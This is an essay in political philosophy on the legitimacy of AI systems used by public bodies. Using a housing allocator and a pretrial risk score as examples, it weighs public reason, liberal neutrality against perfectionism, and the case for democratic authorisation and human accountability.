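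On this view, the goal of putting married couples first on the ground that marriage is the best way to live fails, even if most citizens are married and approve of it. Rawls thinks the state has a legitimate interest in the family because society must raise its next generation, but that an appeal to monogamy as such reflects a religious or moral doctrine.

The council could instead defend the same rule by arguing that married tenants move less often and so keep neighbourhoods stable. Rawls leaves room for this sort of argument, and he discusses a historical case in which neither side had to settle whether Christianity was true. In the 1780s, Patrick Henry wanted Virginia to support Christian teachers, arguing that Christian knowledge improved morals and preserved the peace. James Madison replied largely on the same terms, pointing out that colonies with no official church, notably Pennsylvania,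 had prospered.

Officials could examine the council's new argument in the same way, by checking whether married tenants stay longer and, if so, whether the system could use a more direct measure of stability. If the council still insisted on using marriage after a better measure was available, citizens would have good grounds to doubt that stability was its real reason.

An objective function that gives married couples ten extra points does not show why they get them. Officials might have added the points because of a religious doctrine or a mistaken belief about how often tenants move. Anyone applying the test therefore needs the officials' reasons as well as the code. If the system learned its preference for married couples from past decisions, there may be no reason for it, and the authority would have to supply one or remove the preference.

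### The objection that public reason runs out

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason has a role but think that Binns asks too much of it. Rawls wanted public reasons to be complete only on fundamental questions, where he expected agreement to be much easier than on detailed policy. Building an automated system requires many detailed decisions, such as how much bias to tolerate and how to monitor errors. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that reasonable people will disagree about these, and that the designers will have to fall back on private reasons, drawn from their own moral, religious or philosophical views.

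Their main example is a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they would not, and the false positive rate is how often this happens among people who would not reoffend. A false negative is a prediction that someone will not reoffend when they would, and the false negative rate is how often this happens among people who would reoffend.

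Suppose a court uses a risk score to decide which of 1,000 defendants to hold before trial, and that 300 of them would reoffend if released. With invented but realistic numbers, the court's choice might look like this:

| Who the court holds | Held, but would not have reoffended | False positive rate | Released, and reoffend | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with at least a medium score | 210 of 700 | 30% | 60 of 300 | 20% |
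| Only those with a high score | 70 of 700 | 10% | 150 of 300 | 50% |

Moving from the first policy to the second spares 140 people needless jail time but releases 90 more people who will reoffend. People who care most about public safety will want fewer false negatives, while those who care most about wrongful detention will want fewer false positives. (Stone and Mittelstadt appear to swap the two terms, but this doesn't affect their argument.) A more accurate system would make the choice less painful, but someone would still have to make it unless the system were perfect.

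Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the answer depends on disputed facts about how detention affects a person's job, mental health and relationships, and how wrongful detention harms the community. People who agreed on all these facts might still weigh liberty and safety differently. If the court's policy must be one that no reasonable citizen could reject, it is hard to see how either row of the table could meet that requirement.

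The objection is correct that public reason does not yield a single number, but it is less clear that the designers must therefore turn to private reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls public reason indeterminate if it gives no answer to a question, and inconclusive if it supports several answers without ranking them. Public reason looks inconclusive in the reoffending example, because safety and liberty are both values that all reasonable citizens recognise, and a person can defend either policy without mentioning God or the good life.

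Public reason also rules out some policies entirely. For example, a court could not justify a lower threshold for defendants of an unpopular faith by arguing that their religion is false.

### Systems that belong to the basic structure

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions to their objection. One is a system used on people who already share many beliefs, such as members of a profession, which is little help to a state that governs everyone. The other comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that some AI systems have become part of the basic structure of society, the major institutions that Rawls took to be the main subject of justice.

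Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the institutions of society's basic structure now combine people, rules and technology, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. Gabriel concludes that principles of justice apply to AI where it shapes these institutions, and that such systems must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) restates the argument and quotes a definition of the basic structure that includes the constitution, legal procedures and trials, property, the rules of markets, and the family.

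On that definition, a system that guides detention before trial is a strong candidate because it is part of legal procedure. A national housing authority is also a good candidate, because a home affects nearly everything else a person can do. A system that books a town's tennis courts is barely a candidate.

Gabriel's argument answers the objection that design choices are too technical to need public reasons, but it does not show that public reasons will be sufficient to settle those choices. Stone and Mittelstadt say that public reasons will be complete enough where a system belongs to the basic structure, but this fits badly with their own example. Pre-trial detention is about as close to the basic structure as any use of AI could be, yet that does not make it easier to choose between the two policies in the table. An important institution can still face questions too precise for public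 reasons to settle. Such reasons may establish that everyone is entitled to a fair hearing but leave open whether the court should wrongly hold 210 people or 70.

### Letting a fair procedure choose

Many defenders of public reason accept that it often supports several answers and deny that this is a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say its purpose is to ensure that whatever rule the state adopts is justifiable to everyone. The state can then choose among the justifiable rules by a further procedure, as long as that procedure is also justifiable.

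When public reason leads to a stand-off, Rawls thinks citizens should vote for the ordering of political values that they sincerely think most reasonable. He compares them to judges, who may not decide a finely balanced case by appealing to their own politics. The result of the vote is legitimate and binding even though many will think it mistaken, and those who lose can continue to argue against it.

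In the court's case, legislators could debate the two policies and vote. A judge who preferred the losing policy could still accept that the state had chosen fairly. The housing authority could also use accommodation, another option in the literature, by reserving some flats for households with illness and others for overcrowded households when neither group has a clearly better claim. If two households tied, it could draw lots. A lottery seems less suitable for setting the detention threshold, because legislators who can give reasons for their choice should have to give them.

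This reply is persuasive, but it makes heavy demands on government. If an engineer happened to choose the threshold that the legislature would have chosen, the threshold would be publicly justifiable, but the way the state arrived at it would not, because citizens never agreed to let a supplier's employee settle the question. But a complex system can involve hundreds of such choices, and no legislature could vote on them all. Someone would have to identify the ones that seriously affect people and present them in terms legislators could understand. Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation handles disagreements of this kind better, though they would keep public reason for constitutional essentials.

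### When the shared values are themselves biased

Even goals that everyone accepts may be unfair. For much of the twentieth century, a housing authority could have assumed that a household had a male breadwinner, put the tenancy in his name, and met little objection from men or women. If public reason rests on values that a society already shares, it could be used to justify building that assumption into an AI system. Some critics of Binns therefore want societies to audit their shared values as well as their algorithms.

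Rawls has a partial answer. The test in public reason is what people could accept as free and equal citizens, which may differ from what they accept now. He says slavery and the denial of votes to women, both of which once had wide support, violate reciprocity. He also describes women's unequal share of raising children as a long and historic injustice, and says wives have the same basic rights as their husbands. The breadwinner rule fails that standard, however popular it was.

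But the people applying the standard belong to the same society. Officials who have never questioned the breadwinner rule may sincerely believe that free and equal women would accept it. Philosophers can describe a more enlightened citizen who would object, but the more they improve this citizen, the less the result resembles a justification to the real tenants. Raz doubted there was any stable position between what people actually agree to and what is simply justified. A government could at least ask its citizens, though finding out what they share is also difficult.

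Some critics also argue that public reason favours secular people, because some secular considerations, but no religious arguments, are acceptable to everyone. Its defenders may concede this, but they reply that it is a fair consequence of owing reasons to everybody, and that secular doctrines such as utilitarianism face the same restriction. Sceptics go further and deny that any system can be neutral about the good life.

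Rawls wanted the content of public reason to remain open to new conceptions of justice, because otherwise groups that emerge through social change might never gain a proper political voice. An AI authority could make that openness harder to maintain. If its system learned from twenty years of allocations, it may keep favouring the kind of household that officials preferred twenty years ago, even after public opinion has changed.

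## The view that no system can be neutral about the good life

Almost anyone can accept a housing authority's goal of rehousing families whose homes endanger their health. Sceptics of neutrality point out that the AI system allocating the flats still has to weigh a grandmother's arthritis against a teenager's depression, and to decide whether a cousin sleeping on the sofa belongs to the household. However it settles these questions, the allocation will favour some ways of living over others.

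Some sceptics say that nobody can build a neutral system. Perfectionists say that the state should not seek one, because it ought to help people live well. A person can accept either claim without the other. Seth Lazar finds neutrality attractive but hard to achieve with software, whereas the philosopher George Sher thinks governments should stop aiming at it.

### Why software makes neutrality harder

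Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, compares law with the software through which people deal with one another, such as social networks, online marketplaces and chatbots. He thinks neither can achieve neutrality of outcome. He argues that neutrality of justification is a sensible aim for a government that works through law, because law mostly sets outer limits. People who disagree about how to live can agree to ban assault much more easily than they could agree on how to rank all the permissible ways to spend a Sunday. Within the limits it sets, the state can leave people alone. If no statute mentions chess, people may play it without the state having praised or condemned it.

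The designers of a platform cannot stand back like this, because they build everything that users can do there. They decide which posts to allow, how to rank them and how many people will see each one. If they try to avoid these decisions, Lazar says, the most extreme and emotive posts rise to the top. Even encrypting messages so that the company cannot read them is a choice about what the platform should be like. A platform has no natural default, so he thinks its designers have to make moral judgments about every part of it.

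Lazar also thinks platform designers have no middle ground between forbidding something and endorsing it. Offline, people can do most things unless a law stops them, but on a platform they can do only what someone has made possible, and a company that knowingly keeps a feature running contributes to what people do with it. Governments often excuse unequal results by pointing to free choice. If churches fill up and chess clubs close under fair laws, officials can say that citizens chose this. Lazar doubts that designers can use this excuse, since they decided which options users had. He accepts that his argument assumes a moral difference between doing something and allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject this difference.

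Neutrality is appealing partly because, in at least some areas of life, things go tolerably well when those in charge leave people alone. Lazar's remaining argument is that doing so online invariably produces a "toxic mess", mostly because anonymity, fleeting encounters and platforms that reward confrontation make it hard to keep up ordinary standards of behaviour.

### Whether these arguments reach a housing office

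Lazar writes mainly about private platforms. A housing office, by contrast, acts under a statute, decides individual claims, and does not host interactions among its applicants. Each of his arguments therefore has to be checked separately to see whether it applies to such an office.

The argument about the number of choices applies best to AI systems. Human officials also had to rank applicants for scarce flats, but a councillor could read through a points scheme with a dozen headings. A system trained on past cases may distinguish applicants by thousands of combinations of records. All of these distinctions might track need, but having so many makes it more likely that at least one rests on a conception of the good, and makes that one harder to find.

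How neutral an office can be also depends on the form of the benefit. An office that pays a fixed sum in cash to everyone below an income limit makes few choices and can ignore how people spend the money. If the same office issued payment cards and had an AI system approve each purchase, it would have to decide whether people could buy beer, bibles or guitar lessons, which would put it in much the same position as Lazar's platform designers.

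The argument about endorsement is less convincing here. A city that builds a road makes it easier to drive to the casino and to the mosque, and nobody thinks the city is approving of either. Similarly, an authority that gives a flat to the neediest household helps the tenants live as they like without commending how they live. Automation also does little to weaken housing officials' excuse that citizens chose the result. That excuse was never very credible, because the office itself decides who gets the flat.

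Lazar's point applies to the application form. He uses "pre-emptive governance" to mean control that shapes what people are able to do, rather than forbidding or punishing actions as a law would. Suppose the online form accepts no more than two adults. Three generations who want to live together can't apply as one household. On a paper form, they could have written a note in the margin for a clerk. Perhaps nobody at the authority disapproves of such families and the engineers didn't think of them. The family is still worse off than if it had been refused, because it has no decision to appeal.

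The argument about toxic results hardly applies here, because applicants do not interact with each other through the system. An authority could take a hands-off approach by posting empty flats online and giving each one to whoever clicked first. This would unfairly favour people with free mornings and fast connections, but that unfairness has little to do with taking sides about the good life.

So Lazar gives an AI authority good reasons to keep its choices few and its forms open, but he does not show, or claim to show, that it cannot justify its decisions neutrally. He concludes that neutrality of justification is harder for software than for law, other things equal. Even if such neutrality proves impossible, he thinks people should keep aiming for liberal pluralism, which he grounds in liberty, equality and collective self-determination.

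How hard it is to be neutral also depends on how neutrality is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes a state that promotes one religion because this keeps the peace. The reason is neutral, but some defenders of neutrality, including Alan Patten, would not call the policy neutral. One response is to also bar the state from pursuing neutral ends by trying to promote some permissible conceptions of the good over others. A council that set out to encourage marriage to keep neighbourhoods stable would then fail the test, even if its evidence about stability were sound.

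### The case for taking sides

Perfectionists think this effort to be neutral is a mistake. Joseph Raz, whose service conception of authority supports the permissive view, is also the most influential of them. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall credits Raz, his former teacher, with finding a way to combine perfectionism and liberalism, which most people had thought incompatible.

Raz regards autonomy, the ability to make a life largely through one's own choices, as part of living well. Exercising it requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, and he argues that some of these will disappear unless the state supports them. He fears that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of the culture. He also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it for something good, so the state takes nothing of value from people when it removes a worthless option. In his words,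 "Providing, preserving or protecting bad options does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy."

This last step is the most disputed. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds it too strong to say that bad options do not matter to the value of autonomy. A man who gives up gambling while the casino is still open seems to have achieved something that a man locked out of every casino has not. Raz's earlier steps do not depend on this one, and they support subsidizing choirs and workshops but not closing casinos.

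Sher (2009), in the *Conclusion* to *Beyond Neutrality*, argues less from choice than from what makes a life good. He holds that knowledge, excellence and virtue make people's lives better, and that governments often have ample reason to promote such lives. He rejects attempts to base neutrality on the value of autonomy, on respect for it, or on the dangers of a state that takes sides. One of his arguments resembles the claim that neutrality is impossible. Every government shapes its citizens' preferences and incentives, whether it means to or not, so Sher reasons that doing this on purpose does no further damage to autonomy.

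A housing system that awards points for overcrowding already gives applicants a small incentive to take in relatives. On Sher's argument, the authority would do no extra harm to autonomy if it awarded the points because family life is good for people. But unintended incentives tend to push people in different directions, and officials have no reason to defend them. Once an authority makes family life a goal, a system that searches for the best-scoring allocations will push every applicant the same way, and will push harder as it improves.

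In *Liberal neutrality on the good: An Autopsy*, Richard Arneson argues against neutrality and questions its supporters' appeal to religious tolerance. He is one of the perfectionists who list things that are good for people without deriving the list from a theory of human nature. He thinks the state can promote a sound doctrine about the good without disrespecting anyone.

That last claim conflicts with Charles Larmore's argument that respecting people means justifying coercion to them on terms they can share. Perfectionists answer that we owe respect to people, who can change their minds, and not to the views they currently hold. They argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that a state that openly gives its reasons for favouring a way of life treats citizens as capable of responding to reasons. Martha Nussbaum replies that people's views about the good life are so much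 a part of their search for meaning that a government which denigrates those views suggests the people who hold them are worth less than others.

Perfectionists also deny that it is insulting to assume people can be wrong about how to live. The state already enforces a view of justice that some citizens reject, and few people conclude that it regards those citizens as inferior. This is a fair point about a public campaign or an arts grant, but it is much less persuasive when the state gives an unmarried mother a lower place in the housing queue, because rejecting the state's reasons will not get her a flat.

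Liberals who want to avoid this dispute sometimes argue that promoting the good defeats itself, since a life goes well only if the person living it endorses it. *Liberal Neutrality Conference*, a report of a philosophers' meeting, records the objection that this is itself a controversial claim about the good life. The argument works best for activities such as worship, which seems worthless without belief, but it does not show that people gain nothing from a museum they visited only because the tickets were cheap.

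### AI that helps people flourish

Few people have asked whether perfectionism could guide the design of AI systems. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues come close to doing so in *Positive Alignment* (2026). The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They argue that AI alignment, the effort to make systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. They want systems that also support human flourishing, which in the research they draw on covers health, meaning, character and close relationships.

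Laukkonen and colleagues do not think developers can align AI systems from a neutral position, because any call for alignment includes a cultural point of view. Values that look uncontroversial to people shaped by the Enlightenment, such as free thinking and physical safety, have opponents elsewhere. They suggest that organisations could base systems on goods that many cultures share, such as safety, relationships and the power to act for oneself, but admit that not everyone accepts these either.

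Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance towards flourishing from technocratic imposition of it. In consented guidance, a person authorises a system to help her live up to her own goals, such as drinking less. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines the goals or enforces them on her behalf. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to keep the power to decide what a system pursues. They leave open what standing companies and democratic institutions have, and when a system may resist what a user says she wants. But they insist that any centralised attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism".

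They would rather let many bodies supply values on top of a shared model. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and a community that disliked its association's settings could copy them, change them and leave. This resembles what the philosopher Joseph Chan calls multi-centred perfectionism, in which the state is not the only body, or even the main one, that promotes good lives (cited in Wall 2017, *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*).

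The proposal suits an assistant that people choose for themselves, but it cannot work for a housing authority. If two families want the same flat, they cannot each have it allocated by a system that holds their own values, and the family that loses cannot take its application to a rival authority. At most, the authority could offer limited choices, such as letting households say which districts and layouts they prefer.

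Laukkonen and colleagues accept that government specifications can make sense for certain public uses, but say their legitimacy will depend on transparent objectives, accountability and real choice for users. An AI authority could meet the first two conditions, but it will struggle to meet the third where only one public body allocates homes. By their standard, an AI authority that ranked applicants by how much each would flourish looks like imposition. Their paper proposes a research programme, and they acknowledge that few of the institutions they imagine have operated at scale.

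### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Liberals can grant that no system is perfectly neutral and still object to one built without any attempt at neutrality. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* treats neutrality as a constraint that carries weight but is sometimes outweighed by other considerations. An authority can depart from neutrality to keep a disabled child near her school and still be committed to it, just as a person can break a promise in an emergency and still be committed to keeping promises.

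An ideal that nobody can reach can also help to rank what people can reach. No judge is completely impartial, yet everyone prefers a judge with no shares in the defendant's company. Suppose the housing authority must choose between three systems:

- The first gives married couples extra points because marriage is the best way to live.
- The second gives extra points to any couple who have lived together for five years, because they move less often.
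- The third measures directly how likely a household is to move, and ignores relationships.

None of them is neutral in outcome, since even the third disadvantages people who like to move around. But someone who cares about neutrality can still rank the third above the second and the second above the first.

Systems are not always so easy to compare. Tahzib (2019) argues that neutrality has several dimensions: the consequences of a policy, its justification and the intentions behind it. One system could therefore be more neutral than another in one respect and less neutral in a different one, just as a helmet law that exempts Sikhs can be when compared with one that does not. When dimensions conflict, someone has to decide which matters more, and people with different conceptions of the good may disagree about that too. A ranking that works only in clear cases still lets an authority discard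 the worst systems before it argues about the others.

If neutrality comes in degrees, the two camps may also be closer than they seem. Lovett and Whitfield distinguish strong from weak versions of both neutrality and perfectionism. They argue that the weak versions are compatible with non-domination, the republican ideal that nobody should be subject to another's arbitrary power.

### When citizens cannot leave

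Liberals also fear that a perfectionist state would use its power badly, whether or not neutrality is achievable. Its officials may have false beliefs about the good, or act clumsily on true ones. Friendship improves almost any life, but a state that tried to produce it directly could easily do more harm than good. If a housing system scored tenants on how many neighbours they had visited, for example, tenants might visit to raise their scores rather than to make friends.

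An AI authority makes such mistakes harder to escape. A family that needs public housing usually has only one place to apply, while a person who finds a chatbot preachy can switch to another. A setting in a national system also affects every applicant in the same way, whereas an official who believes that country life is healthier can affect only the files on her desk, and her colleague may believe the opposite. Lazar argues that how great a power is depends partly on small effects added up over many people. By that measure, a bonus that moves each household only a few places in the ranking can be a serious exercise of power.

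Ronald Dworkin, another defender of liberal independence, accepted that other people's ideas about how to live will always influence us. He wanted that influence to come from millions of separate decisions, and objected when a political majority imposed its ideas on everyone. A single system that allocates homes according to one idea of a good life would replace many of those separate decisions.

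Perfectionists reply that critics exaggerate the danger, that legal rights can contain it, and that a state too incompetent to promote the good may also be too incompetent to enforce justice. But a state has to enforce some view of justice, because someone must settle who owns what and who gets the flat. It does not have to promote family life or opera, so it can avoid the risk of promoting them badly.

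### What a perfectionist would still forbid

A perfectionist can reject an AI authority that grades people's lives. Raz thought the state may coerce people only to prevent harm, including harm to themselves. Most perfectionists prefer gentler methods, such as subsidies. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a moderate version that uses only indirect coercion and argues that this need not be unfair to any group.

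Withholding a home falls somewhere between a subsidy and a threat. But Raz holds that the state has a duty to sustain the conditions for autonomy, and it is hard to see how anyone could be autonomous without secure housing and enough money to live on. An authority that used housing or income to steer people towards better lives would damage the autonomy it was supposed to protect. A perfectionist who accepts this could still support council subsidies for choirs.

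Steven Wall has proposed a further limit that a perfectionist can accept. The state should be neutral, in the support it gives, between ideals of the good that are present in a society and that reason cannot rank. The woman who wants three generations under one roof and the man who wants a small flat and no obligations both seem to have reasonable ideals, and neither is clearly better. The housing system may not favour one over the other under Wall's principle. Wall and a defender of neutrality would give an authority the same instruction for most of its choices.

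A perfectionist should be wary of telling a system to maximise excellence. Some versions of perfectionism give extra weight to the greatest achievements, so a system that followed them literally might house a gifted violinist ahead of a family of six. Egalitarian versions avoid this result, and so do versions that add separate principles of justice, but an authority would have to build these limits into the system.

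The perfectionist reply about respect requires openness. If the state respects people by giving them its reasons for favouring a way of life, a system that lowers someone's score without their knowledge does not respect them. Sher's position also requires firm liberal rights, which an AI authority could not override, however good the idea of a worthwhile life it applies.

The remaining dispute is over what the state may do about unreasonable ways of living. Raz thought that some conceptions of the good are worthless and demeaning, and that political action may curtail them. A benefits office that took this view could block its payment cards at casinos on the ground that a life spent gambling is a bad one. A defender of neutrality might accept the same block, but only for a reason such as unpaid rent or hungry children, and would want the office to lift it for a claimant who gambled and still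 paid the bills.

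## The view that citizens must authorise the system and be able to resist it

Defenders of democratic authorisation think that the housing system would wrong people if no legislator had ever debated how it should rank families and nobody outside the managers' office could change it. They think this would be true even if the system made few mistakes, favoured no faith or type of family, and gave every refused household a clear reason, and even if the statute was vague enough to allow it.

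### Why a wise ruler still wrongs people

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues from three values. The first is liberty, meaning protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. The second is relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as moral equals and whose institutions support this. The third is collective self-determination, in which people together shape the terms on which they live. Power over others threatens all three. If the managers have power over an applicant, she is at risk of them misusing it, and she stands below them in a hierarchy. If they have power over every applicant in the city, the applicants are not governing themselves.

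Good results can outweigh these objections, for instance in an emergency, but they do not remove them. Lazar therefore thinks people would have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator simply because he is a dictator. He takes a similar view of Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The Board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar denies that it has authority to govern, because it exists only by the company's decision.

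Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, the perfectionist critic of neutrality, have defended the opposing view that the right to rule depends only on results. On that view, a tenant who gets the right flat from an unaccountable office has lost nothing. Lazar accepts that someone who receives a justified decision will often have no valid complaint of her own, but he thinks the political community has one, because its members have a right to decide together who holds power over them. The dispute is therefore about whether it is bad to live under another's unchecked control even when the controller treats you well. It is easier to say yes about a dictator than about one housing office in an otherwise democratic state.

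Stone and Mittelstadt explain why each applicant's consent usually cannot make a system legitimate without a vote. Valid consent has to be informed and voluntary, but few applicants could understand the system, and a family that needs public housing has nowhere else to apply. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so a state that relied on consent would most often lack legitimate authority over them. Consent may still be enough for minor services that people can easily do without.

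Stone and Mittelstadt turn instead to equal influence, an idea from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Every government has to limit what people do because people's interests conflict. On this account, power is objectionable when some people decide for others, because that makes them unequal. Democracy avoids this inequality by giving each citizen the same capacity to affect the outcome, though the outcome may still be unfair or unwise.

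### Why authorisation has to be public

Lazar argues that authority depends partly on people being able to know who has it. Suppose a town appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, tells only the people it has picked, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. She was one of those picked, but neither you nor anyone else can check. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give the constables authority.

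Lazar compares authorisation with consent. People cannot give meaningful consent to something they know nothing about. Others need to know about the consent too, or a neighbour who sees a man driving off in your car with your permission would still have reason to stop him. And people must be able to withdraw consent, which they cannot do if nobody can tell whether it is still in force. Lazar derives a publicity requirement from these parallels, under which any reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether power over the community is legitimate and in the right hands.

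An AI authority can meet this requirement without explaining every calculation, but it would have to show which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, and whether changing an irrelevant fact, such as an applicant's race, would change the result. It would also have to show whether the result is robust. If engineers chose among several equally accurate models that would each have housed different families, the public should know that the choice was arbitrary. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay benefits. A class action later revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

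The explanation must also identify the people involved. Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from each decision to the person or body that made it, then to whoever authorised them, and finally to the people as a whole. For the housing authority, the trail would probably break at the supplier, because the legislature authorised the managers and the managers signed a contract with the supplier, but nobody authorised its engineers to make policy.

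One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, because most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that doctors can test a treatment in controlled trials, that patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. By contrast, a state that holds a defendant before trial never finds out what he would have done if released. Housing need, which nobody can measure directly, looks more like the pretrial case than the medical one.

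Another reply is that human officials are opaque too, since nobody can see into their minds. But an applicant can still learn what procedure an official followed, what evidence she relied on and who gave her the power to decide. Lazar thinks public bodies could already explain automated decisions in this way if the law required it.

### Which choices need a vote

Citizens cannot vote on every setting in a housing system, so the view needs an account of representation. Representatives have more influence over decisions than the people who elect them. As Stone and Mittelstadt report, Kolodny answers that representatives should be beholden to the people, who should choose them, determine the policies they enact and be able to contest what they do. This requires free and fair elections, manifestos clear enough to serve as mandates, voters with access to the information to judge them, and ways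 to appeal. Many democracies have institutions that come close to this, so Stone and Mittelstadt would have existing legislatures and regulators authorise AI systems instead of creating new bodies.

On this view, experts make the technical decisions, as they do in insurance. A legislature authorises insurers to sell policies and sets limits, such as capital requirements and a ban on discrimination, but it does not set individual premiums. Similarly, it could authorise an AI housing system, set general guidelines for its design and use, and let engineers decide how best to comply.

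Policy choices can look technical, as when an engineer sets the cut-off for pre-trial detention. Guidelines that require only that the system be "accurate and fair" leave such choices to the engineer. A setting should count as a policy choice if it changes who wins and who loses in a way that informed citizens would argue about. The weight given to illness against overcrowding is therefore a policy choice, but the choice of database is not. The supplier knows the most about these policy settings but has the least reason to point them out to legislators.

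Real elections also fall well short of giving citizens equal influence, because rich and well-organised people have more. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect democracy can confer some, though a sufficiently unequal process confers none. They add that nobody has a duty to find a way to legitimate every system, and that sometimes the right response is to abolish it.

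### A city where nobody can disobey

Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, where most residents spend most of their time. Software controls what they can do there. If one resident tries to hit another, nothing happens. Nobody can steal, and language models block any message that breaks the designers' rules. The city needs no police or punishments because nobody can break the rules.

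Lazar concludes that authority is more basically the right to govern, meaning to settle a community's norms, put them into practice and enforce them if necessary, matched by a duty not to resist the governing power. Philosophers have mostly understood it as the right to make and enforce laws, matched by a duty to obey. On that view, questions of authority could not arise in Pre-Emptopolis, which has no laws and gives nobody the option of disobeying. But they do arise, because someone decided what the residents can do, and it makes sense to ask what gave the decision-maker that right.

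Lazar reconciles this conclusion with his view that people must be able to resist by distinguishing between resisting a ruler and resisting one of the ruler's decisions. A citizen can accept that the council has the right to govern and still defy a particular rule. People also need the option of resisting the ruler in case the ruler's authority lapses or was never real. When they have that option and do not take it, they show at least minimal endorsement of those in charge.

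Ordinary law gives citizens the option to resist, partly by accident. Lazar compares this to insurance. When insurers cannot predict who will fall ill, lucky people end up subsidising unlucky ones, which is fair, although nobody designed insurance to be fair. If genetic tests let insurers tell the two groups apart, the fairness disappears unless someone pays to restore it. Law has similar accidental virtues. Governments lack the resources to watch everyone, so they depend on people choosing to comply, and people can comply only with rules they know about. The rules therefore have to be public, which lets citizens criticise them. Because compliance is a choice, citizens can also refuse openly and invite others to join them.

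Pre-Emptopolis would work equally well without either virtue. Its designers can keep every rule secret and set different rules for different residents, and protesters can gather only if the designers provide a place. Lazar does not expect anyone to build such a city, because software always has flaws and people find ways around it. He uses the example to show what a government would have to provide deliberately once it no longer depended on people's cooperation.

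### Fines that collect themselves

Automated enforcement can weaken the same two virtues even when people are still physically able to break the rules. Suppose the council replaces its parking wardens with cameras that read number plates and take each fine straight from the driver's bank account. The woman with the bad hip can still park in the reserved bay, but she can no longer explain herself to a warden, or refuse to pay and make the council take her to court. The council also has less reason to publicise its rules, since it collects the money whether or not drivers understand them.

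Mass refusal can matter a great deal. In 1990, millions in Britain did not pay the new poll tax, a local charge that took little account of income, and the government soon decided to replace it. Protests and lost votes also played a part. But if the state had been able to deduct the tax automatically from every account, people could not have refused to pay.

Lazar's argument supports the modest claim that a state should not remove the opportunity for open defiance without replacing it. A council could, for example, publish its enforcement rules and wait for a hearing before collecting a disputed fine, though this would cost money and let some guilty drivers delay payment. The argument does not show that every rule should be easy to break. Landlords who ignore fire regulations are also resisting the law, and their tenants would benefit from perfect enforcement.

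The problem is different when an authority hands out benefits, because people can hardly disobey a refusal. A family denied a flat would have to break into an empty one. It can protest or appeal, but until now it has also relied, often without knowing it, on officials who would not carry out a bad instruction.

### One system in place of many officials

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, hold that a public agency has two purposes. One is to carry out the legislature's will faithfully. The other is stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term, including when politicians act rashly. Max Weber's ideal official carries out an order exactly as if he agreed with it. This serves the first purpose, but stewardship often depends on officials who do not behave that way.

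According to Schmitz and Bryson, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that such officials bring different moral dispositions to their work, and that these correct and complement one another. One official may be strict about evidence, another quick to notice distress. Between them, they question odd instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. An older argument is that officials need discretion because no rulebook can cover every case. A more capable information system might reduce that need, but it could not replace the variety of dispositions Zacka describes, and would probably reduce that variety.

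The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares AI systems to an indifferent official, one of the types that Zacka describes. An agency that relied on such systems everywhere would resemble an office where every official was indifferent. Schmitz and Bryson observe that discretion tends to move from many front-line staff to a few system designers and data analysts. If those designers give depression too little weight, no caseworker sees enough of the file to object.

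Variety among officials can be unfair. In Coglianese's example, American disability judges approved claims at enormously different rates, and generous judges elsewhere did not help a claimant who drew a harsh one. If variety only makes results depend on who decides the case, consistency is better.

But the benefits that Zacka describes come mostly from officials checking one another, and an agency can keep those checks without letting each official apply her own standard. It could use one system to rank households while employing a varied staff with the time to read files, the power to stop a decision and legal protection if they report a fault. The staff would need to handle real cases regularly, because people who only supervise a machine tend to trust it too much. Employing them this way would use up some of the money that automation saves.

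Schmitz and Bryson reject both the idea that AI is just a tool and the idea that it could bear responsibility itself. Responsibility works in an agency because people fear losing their jobs, their status or their liberty, whereas anyone who controls a program can delete or rewrite whatever makes it respond to penalties. They think of AI as part of the agency's structure, like its procedures and filing systems, or in their image its "muscles, sinews, and ligaments". It makes the agency more capable, but people must decide where the agency is going. From this they derive three requirements:

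1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
2. Make sure that the people who use a system can verify that it is working correctly.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not stop the agency from being legitimate or from providing stewardship.

The word "just" in the first requirement rules out the familiar tactic of blaming a junior official for the output of a system that she had no power to change. The second requirement does not demand that anyone understand the system's inner workings. For example, if a program highlights where two documents disagree, an official can check by reading both. This kind of check works less well for housing need, which has no independent measure. The third requirement is the most demanding, but Schmitz and Bryson think that agencies can usually meet it, because most are inefficient enough to improve in one respect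 without getting worse in the other.

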